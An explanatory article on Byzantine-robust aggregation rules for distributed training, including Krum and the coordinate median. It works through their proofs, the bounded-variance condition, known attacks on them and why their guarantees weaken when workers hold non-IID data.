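# Krum and the coordinate median under non-IID data: the bounded-variance assumption and what happens when it fails

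## Distributed training with faulty workers, and the two aggregation rules

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, a long list of numbers, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step, a computer draws a small random batch of examples (a mini-batch), computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

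When the data or the model outgrow one machine, or when the data must stay with their owners, several machines share the work. In the usual arrangement a server holds the parameters and n workers hold data. Each round, the server sends the current parameters x to every worker. Worker i computes a gradient Vᵢ on a mini-batch of its own data and returns it. The server then combines the n vectors into one and takes a step:

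x_new = x − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here γ is the step size and F is the aggregation rule, which turns n vectors into one. F is usually the average.

Averaging works if every worker returns a real gradient, but workers sometimes fail to do so. In *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning*, Pinot and Gupta (2023) list software bugs, hardware crashes, poisoned or irrelevant data, and machines hacked by an outsider as causes. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, study silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without any error message and later computations use it. They cite an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect training every one to two weeks.

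When anyone can join a training run, some workers may be malicious. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet with unvetted contributors. A validator scored contributions, mainly by how much each one lowered the loss on small batches of data. The system then rescaled the accepted contributions relative to their median length before averaging them, so that no single oversized update could dominate.

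### The Byzantine model, and why averaging fails

Theorists cover all these cases with one pessimistic model, which goes back to 1982 work on distributed computing by Lamport and colleagues. Up to f of the n workers are Byzantine, meaning that they may send any vector, and the server does not know which ones they are. The fraction f/n is written δ. The server is assumed to be trustworthy.

The model also gives the attacker a lot of information. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the paper that introduced Krum, assume that Byzantine workers can coordinate and know both the aggregation rule and every vector the other workers propose. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, also let the attacker know all the data and the server's random choices, and control a different set of machines in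 each round. Real faulty workers rarely have this much information, but a guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against a crashed process or a bad chip. A Byzantine worker has no meaningful loss, so the server tries to minimise the average loss of the honest workers only.

Against such an opponent the average has no defence at all, and neither does any other weighted sum. Blanchard and colleagues prove this in two lines. Suppose F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ with non-zero weights, and suppose that worker n is Byzantine and wants the server to output some vector U. It sends

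Vₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)

and substitution gives

F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁ + (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) = U.

Suppose six honest workers return the gradients (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). Their sum is (15, 12) and their average is (2.5, 2). A faulty seventh worker can use the recipe above to make the average of all seven (−1, 3) by sending 7·(−1, 3) − (15, 12) = (−22, 9). This reverses the sign of the first coordinate, so the server moves the first parameter the wrong way.

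The server could cancel the damage by giving that worker a weight of zero, but it would have to know which worker to exclude. Chen and colleagues point out that averaging a random subset does not help either, because their attacker knows which subset the server has drawn. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that even moderate values from a few machines, which are hard to detect, can significantly reduce performance.

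### Four replacements for the average

The average minimises the sum of squared distances to the vectors received. Because the distances are squared, a distant vector has a disproportionate influence on the average, and the robust rules differ mainly in how they reduce that influence.

The geometric median is the point y that minimises the sum of unsquared distances, ‖V₁ − y‖ + … + ‖Vₙ − y‖, and it need not coincide with any of the inputs. Chen and colleagues divide the workers' gradients into groups, average each group, and take the geometric median of the averages.

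The k-th entry of the coordinate median is the median of the k-th entries of V₁, …, Vₙ. As long as fewer than half the values are forged, this median lies between two values that honest workers sent. In the example, the honest first coordinates are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, so the median of all seven stays between 2 and 3 whatever the seventh worker sends. The output can combine entries from different workers into a vector that no worker sent.

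The trimmed mean also works one coordinate at a time. It discards the same fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values, commonly f values at each end, and averages the rest. Yin and colleagues analyse this rule alongside the coordinate median.

Krum works on whole vectors. (Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.) For each received vector Vᵢ the server finds the n − f − 2 other vectors closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them:

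s(i) = sum of ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours j of i

Krum outputs the vector with the smallest score, breaking ties in favor of the worker with the lower index. The rule requires n > 2f + 2. Some later work, including *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), uses a variant that leaves out the f furthest vectors instead of the original's f + 1.

With n = 7 and f = 1, each vector in the example has four neighbours that count.

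| Vector | Squared distances to its four nearest | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 2, 4, 4 | 11 |
| (3, 1) | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 12 |
| (4, 1) | 1, 4, 8, 10 | 23 |
| (1, 2) | 2, 2, 5, 8 | 17 |
| (2, 3) | 2, 2, 4, 5 | 13 |
| (3, 4) | 2, 8, 9, 10 | 29 |
| (−22, 9) | 578, 612, 640, 650 | 2480 |

Krum returns (2, 1). The coordinate median takes the fourth of the seven sorted values in each coordinate and gives (2, 2), which is not among the inputs. The trimmed mean, with one value removed at each end, gives (2.2, 2.2), and the geometric median is close to (2.03, 2.0). All four have the right sign in both coordinates. Krum's output is the furthest from the honest average of (2.5, 2), at a distance of about 1.1, compared with 0.5 for the coordinate median. This ranking could change with different numbers, but Krum always returns one worker's gradient and discards the other n − 1.

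Multi-Krum reduces that waste by averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores. With m = n − f = 6, it recovers (2.5, 2) exactly in this example, because the six lowest scores happen to belong to the six honest workers. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to plain Krum. The definitions have otherwise changed little since 2017. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of hospitals that train a model together, compares the coordinate median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum, and still scores Krum with n − f − 2 neighbours.

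### Why Krum counts only near neighbours

A simpler rule outputs the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, which is the received vector nearest to the overall average. This rule tolerates a single Byzantine worker. In the example, the overall average is (−1, 3) and the nearest received vector is (1, 2), which an honest worker sent.

Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding workers can defeat the rule of choosing the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. One sends a vector far from the rest, which shifts the average, and the other sends the shifted average. Suppose an eighth worker joins the example and sends (−1, 3), the average of the first seven vectors. The average of all eight is still (−1, 3), so no vector can have a smaller sum of squared distances than the planted one. Its sum is 570, while the best honest vector,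 (1, 2), has 610, so the server selects the planted vector. By moving the distant vector further out, the two workers can place the planted vector as far from the honest ones as they like.

With f = 2, Krum scores each of the same eight vectors using its 8 − 2 − 2 = 4 nearest neighbours. The planted vector scores 5 + 9 + 13 + 17 = 44, while (2, 1) still scores 11, so Krum still returns (2, 1). The decoy no longer affects the result because it is not among the four nearest neighbours of any other vector.

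This works beyond the example because Krum scores each vector using its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. An honest vector has at least n − f − 1 honest peers, so its nearest neighbours need not include a distant Byzantine vector. A Byzantine vector has at most f − 1 Byzantine peers, so at least n − 2f − 1 of its nearest neighbours are honest, and its score is low only if it is close to them. Krum can therefore still return a Byzantine vector, but only one close to honest vectors.

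This protection takes extra computing time. Krum compares every pair of vectors, so its running time grows with n² times the number of parameters, whereas the running time of the coordinate median grows only in proportion to n.

### Clusters, outliers and the two sources of spread

All of these rules rely on the idea that honest gradients cluster around the true gradient, so a vector far from the cluster is suspect. In the example, no two honest vectors are more than about 3.2 apart, while the forged one is 24 away from its nearest neighbour. The server has no other evidence because it never sees the data and cannot recompute the gradients.

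This evidence is stronger when the cluster is tighter. Pinot and Gupta start from the extreme case in which all honest workers send exactly the same vector, so the server can take a majority vote and ignore everything else. The more the honest vectors spread out, the farther a Byzantine vector can be from the true gradient without standing out.

Spread among honest gradients also makes honest workers harder to identify, because the server can confuse a Byzantine gradient with a correct one from an honest worker with unusual data, as Allouah and colleagues observe. The early literature did not always separate the two cases. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, lists "biases in local datasets" among the causes of failure, next to software bugs and attackers. Later work on heterogeneous data treats a worker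 with unusual data as honest, and its gradient as one the server should average. The original proofs for Krum and the coordinate median avoid the issue by assuming that all honest workers draw their data from one distribution.

To measure the spread, let Lᵢ be the average loss over all of worker i's data. Its gradient ∇Lᵢ is worker i's full gradient, and ∇L_H is the average of the honest workers' full gradients.

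Sampling noise, σ², is the expected squared distance between the gradient a worker sends and its own full gradient:

σ² = E‖Vᵢ − ∇Lᵢ‖²

For example, a worker with a folder of cat and dog photographs may draw fifteen cats and ten dogs in one round, then ten cats and fifteen dogs in the next. The two gradients will differ even though the folder has not changed.

Heterogeneity, G², is the mean squared distance between the honest workers' full gradients and their average:

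G² = (1/(n − f)) · sum of ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇L_H‖² over the honest workers i

If one worker has mostly photos of cats and another has mostly photos of dogs, their gradients differ even when each worker uses all its photos. Data drawn from different distributions on different workers are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed).

Notation varies between papers. The Krum paper uses σ² for the noise per coordinate, so the total over d parameters is dσ². Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, write ζ² where Allouah and colleagues write G². In theorems, both quantities are usually upper bounds that hold for all parameter values.

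An honest worker's message differs from ∇L_H by its sampling error, Vᵢ − ∇Lᵢ, plus the offset due to its data, ∇Lᵢ − ∇L_H. The sampling error is zero on average, so the cross term vanishes from the expected squared distance to ∇L_H, which is σ² + G² when averaged over the honest workers. An aggregation rule receives only the messages, in which the two errors are already combined.

A worker that uses b examples per mini-batch instead of one divides its sampling noise by b but does b times the computation. A larger batch does not reduce G², however. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that increasing the batch size does not make the workers' gradients more alike when the data are split by class.

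## Krum's proof and the variance condition it needs

Krum is useful only if the vector it returns points uphill on the loss, so that a step in the opposite direction improves the model. Blanchard and colleagues formalize this requirement as (α, f)-Byzantine resilience and prove that Krum satisfies it when the sampling noise is small enough relative to the gradient's length.

### The definition and the result

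Suppose the honest workers' gradients are independent draws from one distribution with mean g, the true gradient. The f Byzantine vectors may depend on the honest ones. An aggregation rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for some angle 0° ≤ α < 90°, if it meets two requirements.

The direction requirement is

⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and E F is the rule's average output over the random mini-batches. A positive inner product means that the average output has a component along the true gradient, so a small enough step lowers the loss on average. The rule may still return a bad vector in some rounds.

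The moment requirement limits the size of the output F. For r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖^r must be at most a linear combination of products of moments of an honest gradient's norm, where the orders in each product add up to r. Without this bound, a rule could be right on average and still ruin the model with an occasional very large step.

Blanchard and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that Krum meets both requirements if n > 2f + 2 and

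η(n, f) · σ < ‖g‖

where

η(n, f)² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

The angle α then satisfies sin α = ησ/‖g‖, because Krum's expected output lies within ησ of g and no vector that close to g makes a larger angle with it. With n = 20, f = 4 and noise equal to 5% of the gradient's length, α is about 28°. In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) call an inequality of this form, in which a constant that depends on n and f multiplies the noise, a variance-to-norm condition.

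### The proof

The proof rests on the distance between two honest gradients. Vᵢ and Vⱼ each differ from g by an independent error with expected squared length σ², so

E‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² = 2σ²

The rest of the argument bounds the distance from Krum's output to g by distances between honest vectors, because the attacker cannot control those.

Let K be the vector that Krum returns, and let M be the average of the honest vectors among its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. At most f neighbours are Byzantine, so M averages at least n − 2f − 2 vectors. Every honest vector has expectation g, and the proof treats M as if it had expectation g as well. The length of an average vector is never more than the average length, so this gives

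‖E K − g‖² ≤ E‖K − M‖²

Suppose first that an honest worker sent K. The squared distance from K to the average of its honest neighbours is at most its average squared distance to them, which is at most 2σ² in expectation.

If a Byzantine worker sent K, the proof uses the fact that K won. Its score is no higher than the score of any honest vector Vᵢ. K's score includes its squared distances to all its honest neighbours, so the average of those distances is at most Vᵢ's score divided by n − 2f − 2. It remains to bound the score of Vᵢ, which has two parts:

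- Vᵢ has at most n − f − 2 honest neighbours, each at an expected squared distance of 2σ² or less.
- Vᵢ may also have up to f Byzantine neighbours, and the attacker chose where to put them. However, Vᵢ has n − f − 1 honest peers and Krum counts only n − f − 2 neighbours, so at least one honest peer is left out. Every counted neighbour is at least as close as that peer. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) gives this as the reason why Krum counts n − f − 2 neighbours and not one more.

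The proof does not know which honest peer is left out, so it replaces the peer's squared distance with the sum over all n − f − 1 peers, which is 2(n − f − 1)σ² in expectation. Altogether, if K is Byzantine, the expected squared distance from K to M is at most

( (n − f − 2) + f(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) · 2σ²

Krum could pick any of the n − f honest vectors or any of the f Byzantine ones. The proof adds the bounds for all n choices to get η²σ². For n = 20 and f = 4, the honest choices contribute 16 · 2σ² = 32σ² and the Byzantine choices 4 · 7.4 · 2σ² = 59.2σ². The sum is 91.2σ², so η is about 9.5.

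The moment requirement follows from similar inequalities. If Krum selects a Byzantine vector, that vector must lie close to honest ones, so its length is at most a constant times the sum of the honest vectors' lengths.

One step of this argument does not hold as written, because M averages only the honest vectors near Krum's choice, and selecting vectors by their position can shift their average away from g. Suppose that each honest worker sends 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so that g = 1, and that four of the twenty workers are Byzantine and send 0. Krum's output K and the average M are then almost always both 0, so K equals M but is at a distance of 1 from g.

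The conclusion still holds in a slightly different form. Allouah and colleagues compare the output with the average of all honest vectors, whose expectation does equal g. Their bound, for the variant of Krum that leaves out f vectors, implies the same kind of guarantee, with a constant of about 2.8 instead of 9.5 when n = 20 and f = 4.

### How small the noise must be

The variance-to-norm condition requires σ to be less than 1/η of the gradient norm. With 20 workers, η is about 9.5 for f = 4 and about 28 for f = 8, so σ must stay below about 10% and 3.5% of the gradient norm, respectively.

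Other rules have conditions of the same form. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, prove one for the coordinate median with the constant √(n − f), and one for the geometric median with the constant √(n − f) · (2n − 2f)/(n − 2f). For n = 20, the largest noise that each condition allows, as a percentage of the gradient norm, is:

| Byzantine workers f | Krum | Coordinate median | Geometric median |
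|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 22.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 4.8% |

The coordinate median's limit becomes looser as the number of attackers grows, which must be an artifact of the proof. These constants come from the proofs and are a poor guide to which rule does better in practice.

Krum's condition also becomes stricter as the number of workers n grows. η grows like √n if the number of attackers is fixed, and like n if the Byzantine fraction δ is fixed. With δ = 20%, η rises from 9.5 at 20 workers to about 69 at 200, where the noise has to stay below 1.5% of the gradient norm. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether a smaller factor is possible.

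Blanchard and colleagues suggest larger mini-batches as a remedy, but the condition can require very large ones. If the noise from a single example is as large as the gradient itself and there are 20 workers, each honest worker needs at least 92 examples per round when f = 4, and more than 800 when f = 8. If the gradient later shrinks to a tenth of its length while the noise per example stays the same, each honest worker needs a hundred times as many examples.

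### The convergence theorem and condition (iv)

Proposition 1 concerns a single round. Blanchard and colleagues' Proposition 2 extends it to a whole training run, and its conclusion is that the true gradient ∇L(x) converges to zero with probability one. The loss need not be convex. The theorem has five conditions:

- (i) The loss is non-negative and three times differentiable, with continuous derivatives.
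- (ii) The step sizes γ have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum.
- (iii) Honest gradients are correct on average, and their second, third and fourth moments do not grow too fast with x.
- (iv) There is a single angle α below 90° such that η · σ(x) ≤ ‖∇L(x)‖ · sin α at every x, where σ(x) is the sampling noise at x.
- (v) Far from the origin, the gradient does not vanish and points roughly away from the origin, so that descent steps bring the model back.

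The proof first uses condition (v) to show that the parameters stay in a bounded region. Inside that region, each round lowers the expected loss by at least about γ(1 − sin α)‖∇L‖², up to an error of order γ². Condition (ii) makes the sum of these errors finite, and the loss cannot fall below zero, so the sum of γ‖∇L‖² over all rounds must be finite. A similar calculation shows that ‖∇L‖ converges. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, its limit must be zero.

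Roberts and Smyth (2022), in *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, remove condition (v), which they point out rules out neural networks with softmax outputs. They need only the second moment of the rule's output and obtain a rate of convergence, but their result holds in expectation, not with probability one. They assume that the aggregation rule is (α, f)-resilient in every round instead of assuming condition (iv) directly, though they note that proofs of resilience for Krum and the geometric median need a condition like it.

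Condition (iv) is hard to satisfy because it applies at every x. At a minimum the right-hand side is zero, so σ(x) must be zero too, which means every mini-batch must give a gradient of exactly zero. This happens when the model fits every example perfectly. Otherwise the gradients of individual examples differ at the minimum, and only their average is zero. For example, suppose the model is a single number x that estimates the mean of scattered measurements a, with loss ½(x − a)². The gradient for one measurement is x − a. Its variance is the variance of the measurements, which is the same at every x, including the minimum.

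Blanchard and colleagues write that where the gradient norm is below ησ, Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice. They therefore interpret the theorem as showing that the model reaches a basin where ‖∇L‖ ≤ ησ and the loss surface is "almost flat". This bound applies to the size of the gradient, so how far such a point lies from a minimum, and how much higher its loss is, depend on the shape of the loss.

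This interpretation is reasonable, but Proposition 2 does not prove it, because the proposition assumes that condition (iv) holds inside the basin too. Guerraoui and colleagues prove a theorem closer to it, which requires the variance-to-norm condition only at points where the gradient norm exceeds some threshold τ. They show that the smallest expected squared gradient norm over the first T rounds is at most the larger of τ² and a term that shrinks like (log T)/√T. The guarantee covers only the best point the run has visited, so the model could still leave the flat region afterwards.

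The same paper contains a proof that the original condition fails when the noise always stays above some positive level. The proof is set in differential privacy, where workers add random noise to their gradients to limit what the server can infer about individual examples. The amount of added noise is the same at all parameter values. Near a minimum of a smooth loss, there are points where the gradient is non-zero but arbitrarily small, and therefore smaller than any fixed multiple of the noise. The condition fails at such points for any aggregation rule and any constant. The argument does not depend on the noise coming from a privacy mechanism, so it also covers ordinary mini-batch noise with the same property.

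### The objection that the condition fails near convergence

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, base an attack on Krum's variance assumption. They argue that the assumption becomes less likely to hold as training converges, because the gradient norm goes to zero while the variance usually does not. They do not dispute Blanchard and colleagues' theorem, but they argue that keeping the output within a bounded distance of the true gradient is not enough, because the output can point the wrong way once that distance exceeds the gradient's length.

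Their example has one parameter and nine workers. Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.22, and three Byzantine workers each send −0.1. Krum scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours and returns the value with the lowest score. Each Byzantine value has two identical copies at distance zero and two honest values close by, so its score is 0.0244. The best honest value, 0, scores 0.0304. Krum therefore returns −0.1, and the server moves the parameter the wrong way.

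Proposition 1 does not cover this case. For n = 9 and f = 3, η is about 11, so the proposition requires the standard deviation of the honest values to be below 9% of the gradient. Here it is about 0.18, more than 80% of the honest average.

The attack also works in higher dimensions. The Byzantine workers all send −ε times the average of the honest gradients, with ε small. When n = 2f + 3, the tightest case that Krum allows, Krum scores each vector by its distances to its f + 1 nearest neighbours. For a Byzantine vector, f − 1 of these are exact copies, so only two honest vectors add to its score. All f + 1 neighbours of an honest vector add to its score, which grows with the number of workers until Krum selects a Byzantine vector. Xie and colleagues prove this for honest gradients that deviate from their average by no more than the average's length, provided that no two of them are too close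 together. Their theorem therefore covers moderate noise, and in this tightest case the constant must grow with n.

Xie and colleagues also tested the attack on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, with 25 workers and mini-batches of 50. Krum failed when 11 Byzantine workers sent small reversed gradients, but it rejected large ones. Blanchard and colleagues had used large reversed gradients, so their experiments had not shown the problem. For n = 25 and f = 11, η is about 59, so the theorem would have required noise below 1.7% of the gradient norm.

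The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so breaking it does not always lead to failure. Guerraoui and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with privacy noise and 15 workers, of which 3 or 6 were Byzantine. They sometimes obtained reasonable accuracy even where their relaxed condition failed. They suggest this is because the condition is stricter than necessary and known attacks are weaker than the worst case the theory allows for. But in the harder settings, each worker needed a batch of at least 1,000 examples to match the accuracy of private training without attacks and with a batch of about 50.

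### Where the proof uses identical data

So far, honest workers' gradients have differed only because of sampling, and all honest workers have had the same expected gradient g. Roberts and Smyth derive this equality, E[g₁] = E[g₂] = …, from the assumption that all the data come from one distribution. The definition of (α, f)-resilience also requires the equality, because it uses a single g. If the workers' data distributions differ, worker i's expected gradient is its own full gradient, gᵢ = ∇Lᵢ, and the natural target is the honest average, ∇L_H. Two steps of Krum's proof then change.

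**The expectation of M.** With identical data, every honest vector has expectation g, so the average of any fixed set of them does too. This is what let the proof replace g with M. With different data, the average depends on which workers are in the set. M may leave out as many as f + 2 honest workers, and the average of the remaining full gradients can then differ from ∇L_H by a squared distance of up to

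G² · (f + 2)/(n − 2f − 2)

where G² is the heterogeneity. For n = 20 this is 0.6G² when f = 4 and 5G² when f = 8.

**The distance between two honest gradients.** Bareilles and colleagues use an identity that makes the change easy to see. The mean squared distance between the members of two groups of vectors equals the variance of one group, plus the variance of the other, plus the squared distance between their means. Applied to all the gradients that workers i and j might send, it gives

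E‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² = 2σ² + ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

With identical data the last term is zero. With different data it enters the proof wherever 2σ² appeared, both for honest choices and for Byzantine ones. If D is the largest distance between any two honest workers' full gradients, each 2σ² becomes at most 2σ² + D². The ball's radius grows from ησ to

η · √(σ² + D²/2)

before adding the shift in M. To give the same guarantee, the proof would need this radius to be smaller than ‖∇L_H‖.

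Like G², D does not fall when the batch grows. It also need not shrink as training converges, because individual gradients can cancel, making ∇L_H zero, without being zero themselves. Suppose the model is one number x and worker i has the loss ½(x − aᵢ)². Half the 16 honest workers have aᵢ = 1 and the other half have −1. Each worker uses all its data, so σ = 0. The honest gradients, x − 1 and x + 1, always differ by 2, but their average, x, is zero at the minimum. With f = 4, the condition becomes 9.5 · √2 < |x|, so the proof gives no guarantee unless |x| is above about 13.5, although every honest worker's own optimum is at 1 or −1. If the workers had identical data and no noise, the condition would hold everywhere except at the minimum.

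In this example, Krum loses its guarantee and also fails to minimize the loss. If the four Byzantine workers copy the gradient x + 1, the server receives twelve copies of x + 1 and eight of x − 1. Each copy of x + 1 has a score of 12 and each copy of x − 1 has a score of 28, so Krum returns x + 1 in every round. When x is between −1 and 0, the true gradient is negative and Krum's output is positive. Training ends at x = −1, where the average honest loss is 1, compared with 0.5 at the minimum. An honest worker could have sent any of the twenty gradients that the server receives.

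Over-parameterised models are a favourable case. As Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) mention in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, these models can have enough capacity for different local losses to share a minimiser. All the gᵢ are then zero at that point, so D vanishes along with the true gradient.

Ruan and colleagues drop the variance-to-norm condition and study any rule whose squared error is at most a constant times the variance of the honest inputs, a class that includes Krum. Training then approaches an error floor with one part proportional to σ² and another proportional to G². They use matching lower bounds to show that plain stochastic gradient descent cannot avoid the σ² part, which comes from sampling noise. This part disappears if each worker sends momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, because sampling errors from different rounds cancel out. The G² part remains with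 or without momentum because the differences between workers' data persist from round to round.

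## The coordinate median's proof and its need for identical data

Krum's guarantee requires the noise to be small relative to the gradient, so it fails where the gradient is small. For the coordinate median, Yin and colleagues instead bound the median's distance from the true gradient by an error Δ, whatever the gradient's size. Training then makes progress until the gradient is about as small as Δ. This bound is useful because Δ shrinks as the workers collect more data, but it shrinks only because all the data come from one distribution.

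### Set-up and assumptions

Each of the n workers holds N data points, all drawn independently from the same distribution once, before training. In every round an honest worker computes the gradient over all N of its points, so there are no mini-batches and the sampling noise σ² is zero. The true gradient is the gradient of the expected loss on a new data point.

The honest gradients still differ, because the workers hold different points. If a single data point's gradient has variance s², summed over coordinates, the honest workers' gradients vary around the true gradient with variance s²/N. This variance counts as heterogeneity G², but it shrinks to zero as N grows, unlike the heterogeneity between workers with different distributions.

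Yin and colleagues make two main assumptions, which must hold at every x. The variance s² must stay below a fixed limit. So must the absolute skewness, which for one coordinate X of a single data point's gradient, with mean μ, is

E|X − μ|³ / (standard deviation of X)³

The absolute skewness is always at least 1, even for symmetric data, and is about 1.6 for a normal distribution. It is large when a few data points have very large gradients.

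For linear regression with features of ±1 and normally distributed errors, Yin and colleagues calculate that the variance grows with the number of parameters and with the distance from the best model. The absolute skewness stays below 480 everywhere. (Their inequalities in fact give √480, or about 22.)

### The error rates

Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, and measuring in units of s, Yin and colleagues obtain:

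- coordinate median: δ/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N
- trimmed mean: δ/√N + 1/√(nN)
- lower bound for any algorithm: δ/√N + 1/√(nN)

These are values of Δ. If the loss is strongly convex (curving upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), the final parameters lie within a constant times Δ of the best ones. For other smooth losses, the gradient's norm is at most √2 · Δ in some round of training.

The term **1/√(nN)** is the ordinary statistical error from having nN data points in total. It would remain if every worker were honest.

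The term δ/√N is the error that Byzantine workers cause. If 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine and all send huge positive values, the median falls between the 50th and 51st of the 90 honest values, instead of between the 45th and 46th. If the honest values are normally distributed with standard deviation s/√N, this shifts the median by about 0.14 s/√N.

No rule can do better in this case. If two possible true gradients lie 0.28 of a worker's standard deviation apart, the honest workers' values overlap so much that forging 10% of the values can make the two cases look identical. The server's output must then be wrong by at least 0.14 standard deviations in one of them. Yin and colleagues' lower bound generalizes this argument for normal data, with the small change that each worker is Byzantine with probability δ.

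The term 1/N comes from skew. An exponential distribution with mean 1 has many small values and a few large ones, so its median is only 0.69. If each worker averages 25 data points from this distribution, the median of the workers' averages is about 0.987, and with 100 points it is about 0.997. The gap between this median and the mean is roughly 1/(3N), and adding workers does not reduce it. In *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021) find the same term in an algorithm designed to use fewer rounds of communication, and also attribute it to skew. They still assume a single distribution.

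With n = 100 workers and δ = 0.1, the terms are:

| Points per worker N | Byzantine term δ/√N | Averaging term 1/√(nN) | Skew term 1/N | One worker alone, 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Skew dominates at N = 25 but stops mattering once each worker has more data points than there are workers. The median then matches the lower bound.

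The trimmed mean has no skew term because it averages most of the honest values, and skew does not bias an average. However, it requires a stronger assumption about tails: the gradients must be sub-exponential, meaning that the chance of a value far from the mean falls at least exponentially with the distance. Unlike the median, it also requires an estimate of δ so that the server can choose how much to trim, and its Byzantine term grows with the trimmed fraction rather than with δ.

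*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees (2022)* attributes the linear dependence on δ in these rates to the assumptions about skewness and tails. With only a bound on the covariance, the error of both rules grows with √δ, which at δ = 1% is a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

### The proof

The proof considers one coordinate of the gradient at a fixed x, where the true value is μ. It tracks the fraction of workers whose values lie below a given threshold, because the median is the threshold at which that fraction reaches one half.

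1. Each honest value is an average of N independent draws with mean μ. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, such an average is nearly normal: the probability that it falls below any point differs from the normal probability by at most 0.4748ρ/√N, where ρ is the limit on the absolute skewness. A normal distribution has half its probability below its mean. The chance that an honest value falls below μ is therefore close to one half.
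2. With many honest workers, the actual share of them below a point is close to this probability. The difference exceeds √(t/(n − f)) with probability at most 2e^(−2t), for any t > 0.
3. The Byzantine workers can change the share among all n workers by at most δ.
4. At the median, the normal probability is therefore within δ + √(t/(n − f)) + 0.4748ρ/√N of one half. Normal values are densely packed around their mean, so a small error in the share means a small error in position. The distance from μ is at most C · s/√N times this sum, where s now refers to the one coordinate. The three parts of the sum become the three terms of the rate.

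Step 1 improves on older analyses of medians of averages, which showed only that the median is as accurate as one honest worker and so gave an error of 1/√N even with no Byzantine workers.

The constant C is about 4 when the sum in step 4 is one third, and it grows without limit as the sum approaches one half. For normal data with n = 100, N = 25 and δ = 0.1, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.49s, which is larger than the typical error of a single honest worker, 0.2s. The median's actual error is much smaller. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error falls with more data than for estimating its size in a small system.

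Training needs a bound that holds for all x at once, because the workers reuse the same data in every round and x therefore depends on those data. Yin and colleagues prove the bound on a fine grid of parameter values and extend it to the points between them using the smoothness of the loss. This brings the number of parameters d into the bound, and the theorem then requires more than four honest workers per parameter, which rules out neural networks. The follow-up paper, *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019), shows how each rate depends on d.

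### What changes when workers have different distributions

Steps 2 and 3 survive without identical data, since they need only independent workers. Steps 1 and 4 do not.

In step 1, each honest worker's value is still nearly normal, but centred on that worker's own mean. The honest values therefore form a mixture of normal distributions with different centres, and the median of this mixture is generally not the average of the centres. As N grows, each worker's value converges to its own mean, and the coordinate median converges to the median of the worker means.

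Suppose that in one coordinate two thirds of the workers have gradient 0 and one third have gradient 3. The average is 1 and the median is 0. This can easily happen in a linear model, where the gradient for a weight is a multiple of the corresponding input feature. Workers whose data never contain the feature send exactly 0. If they are the majority, the median is 0 and the weight never changes, even though changing it would lower the average loss.

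More data per worker makes this worse. Suppose there are many workers, all honest, and a single data point's gradient has a standard deviation of 5 around its worker's mean. The median is about 0.66 with N = 25 data points per worker, 0.34 with N = 100, and 0.03 with N = 10,000, while the correct value stays at 1. In Yin and colleagues' setting, the same increase in N brings the median closer to the true gradient.

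The gap between median and mean has a general limit of one standard deviation. If m is the median and μ the mean of a set of values X, then

|μ − m| ≤ mean of |X − m| ≤ mean of |X − μ| ≤ standard deviation of X

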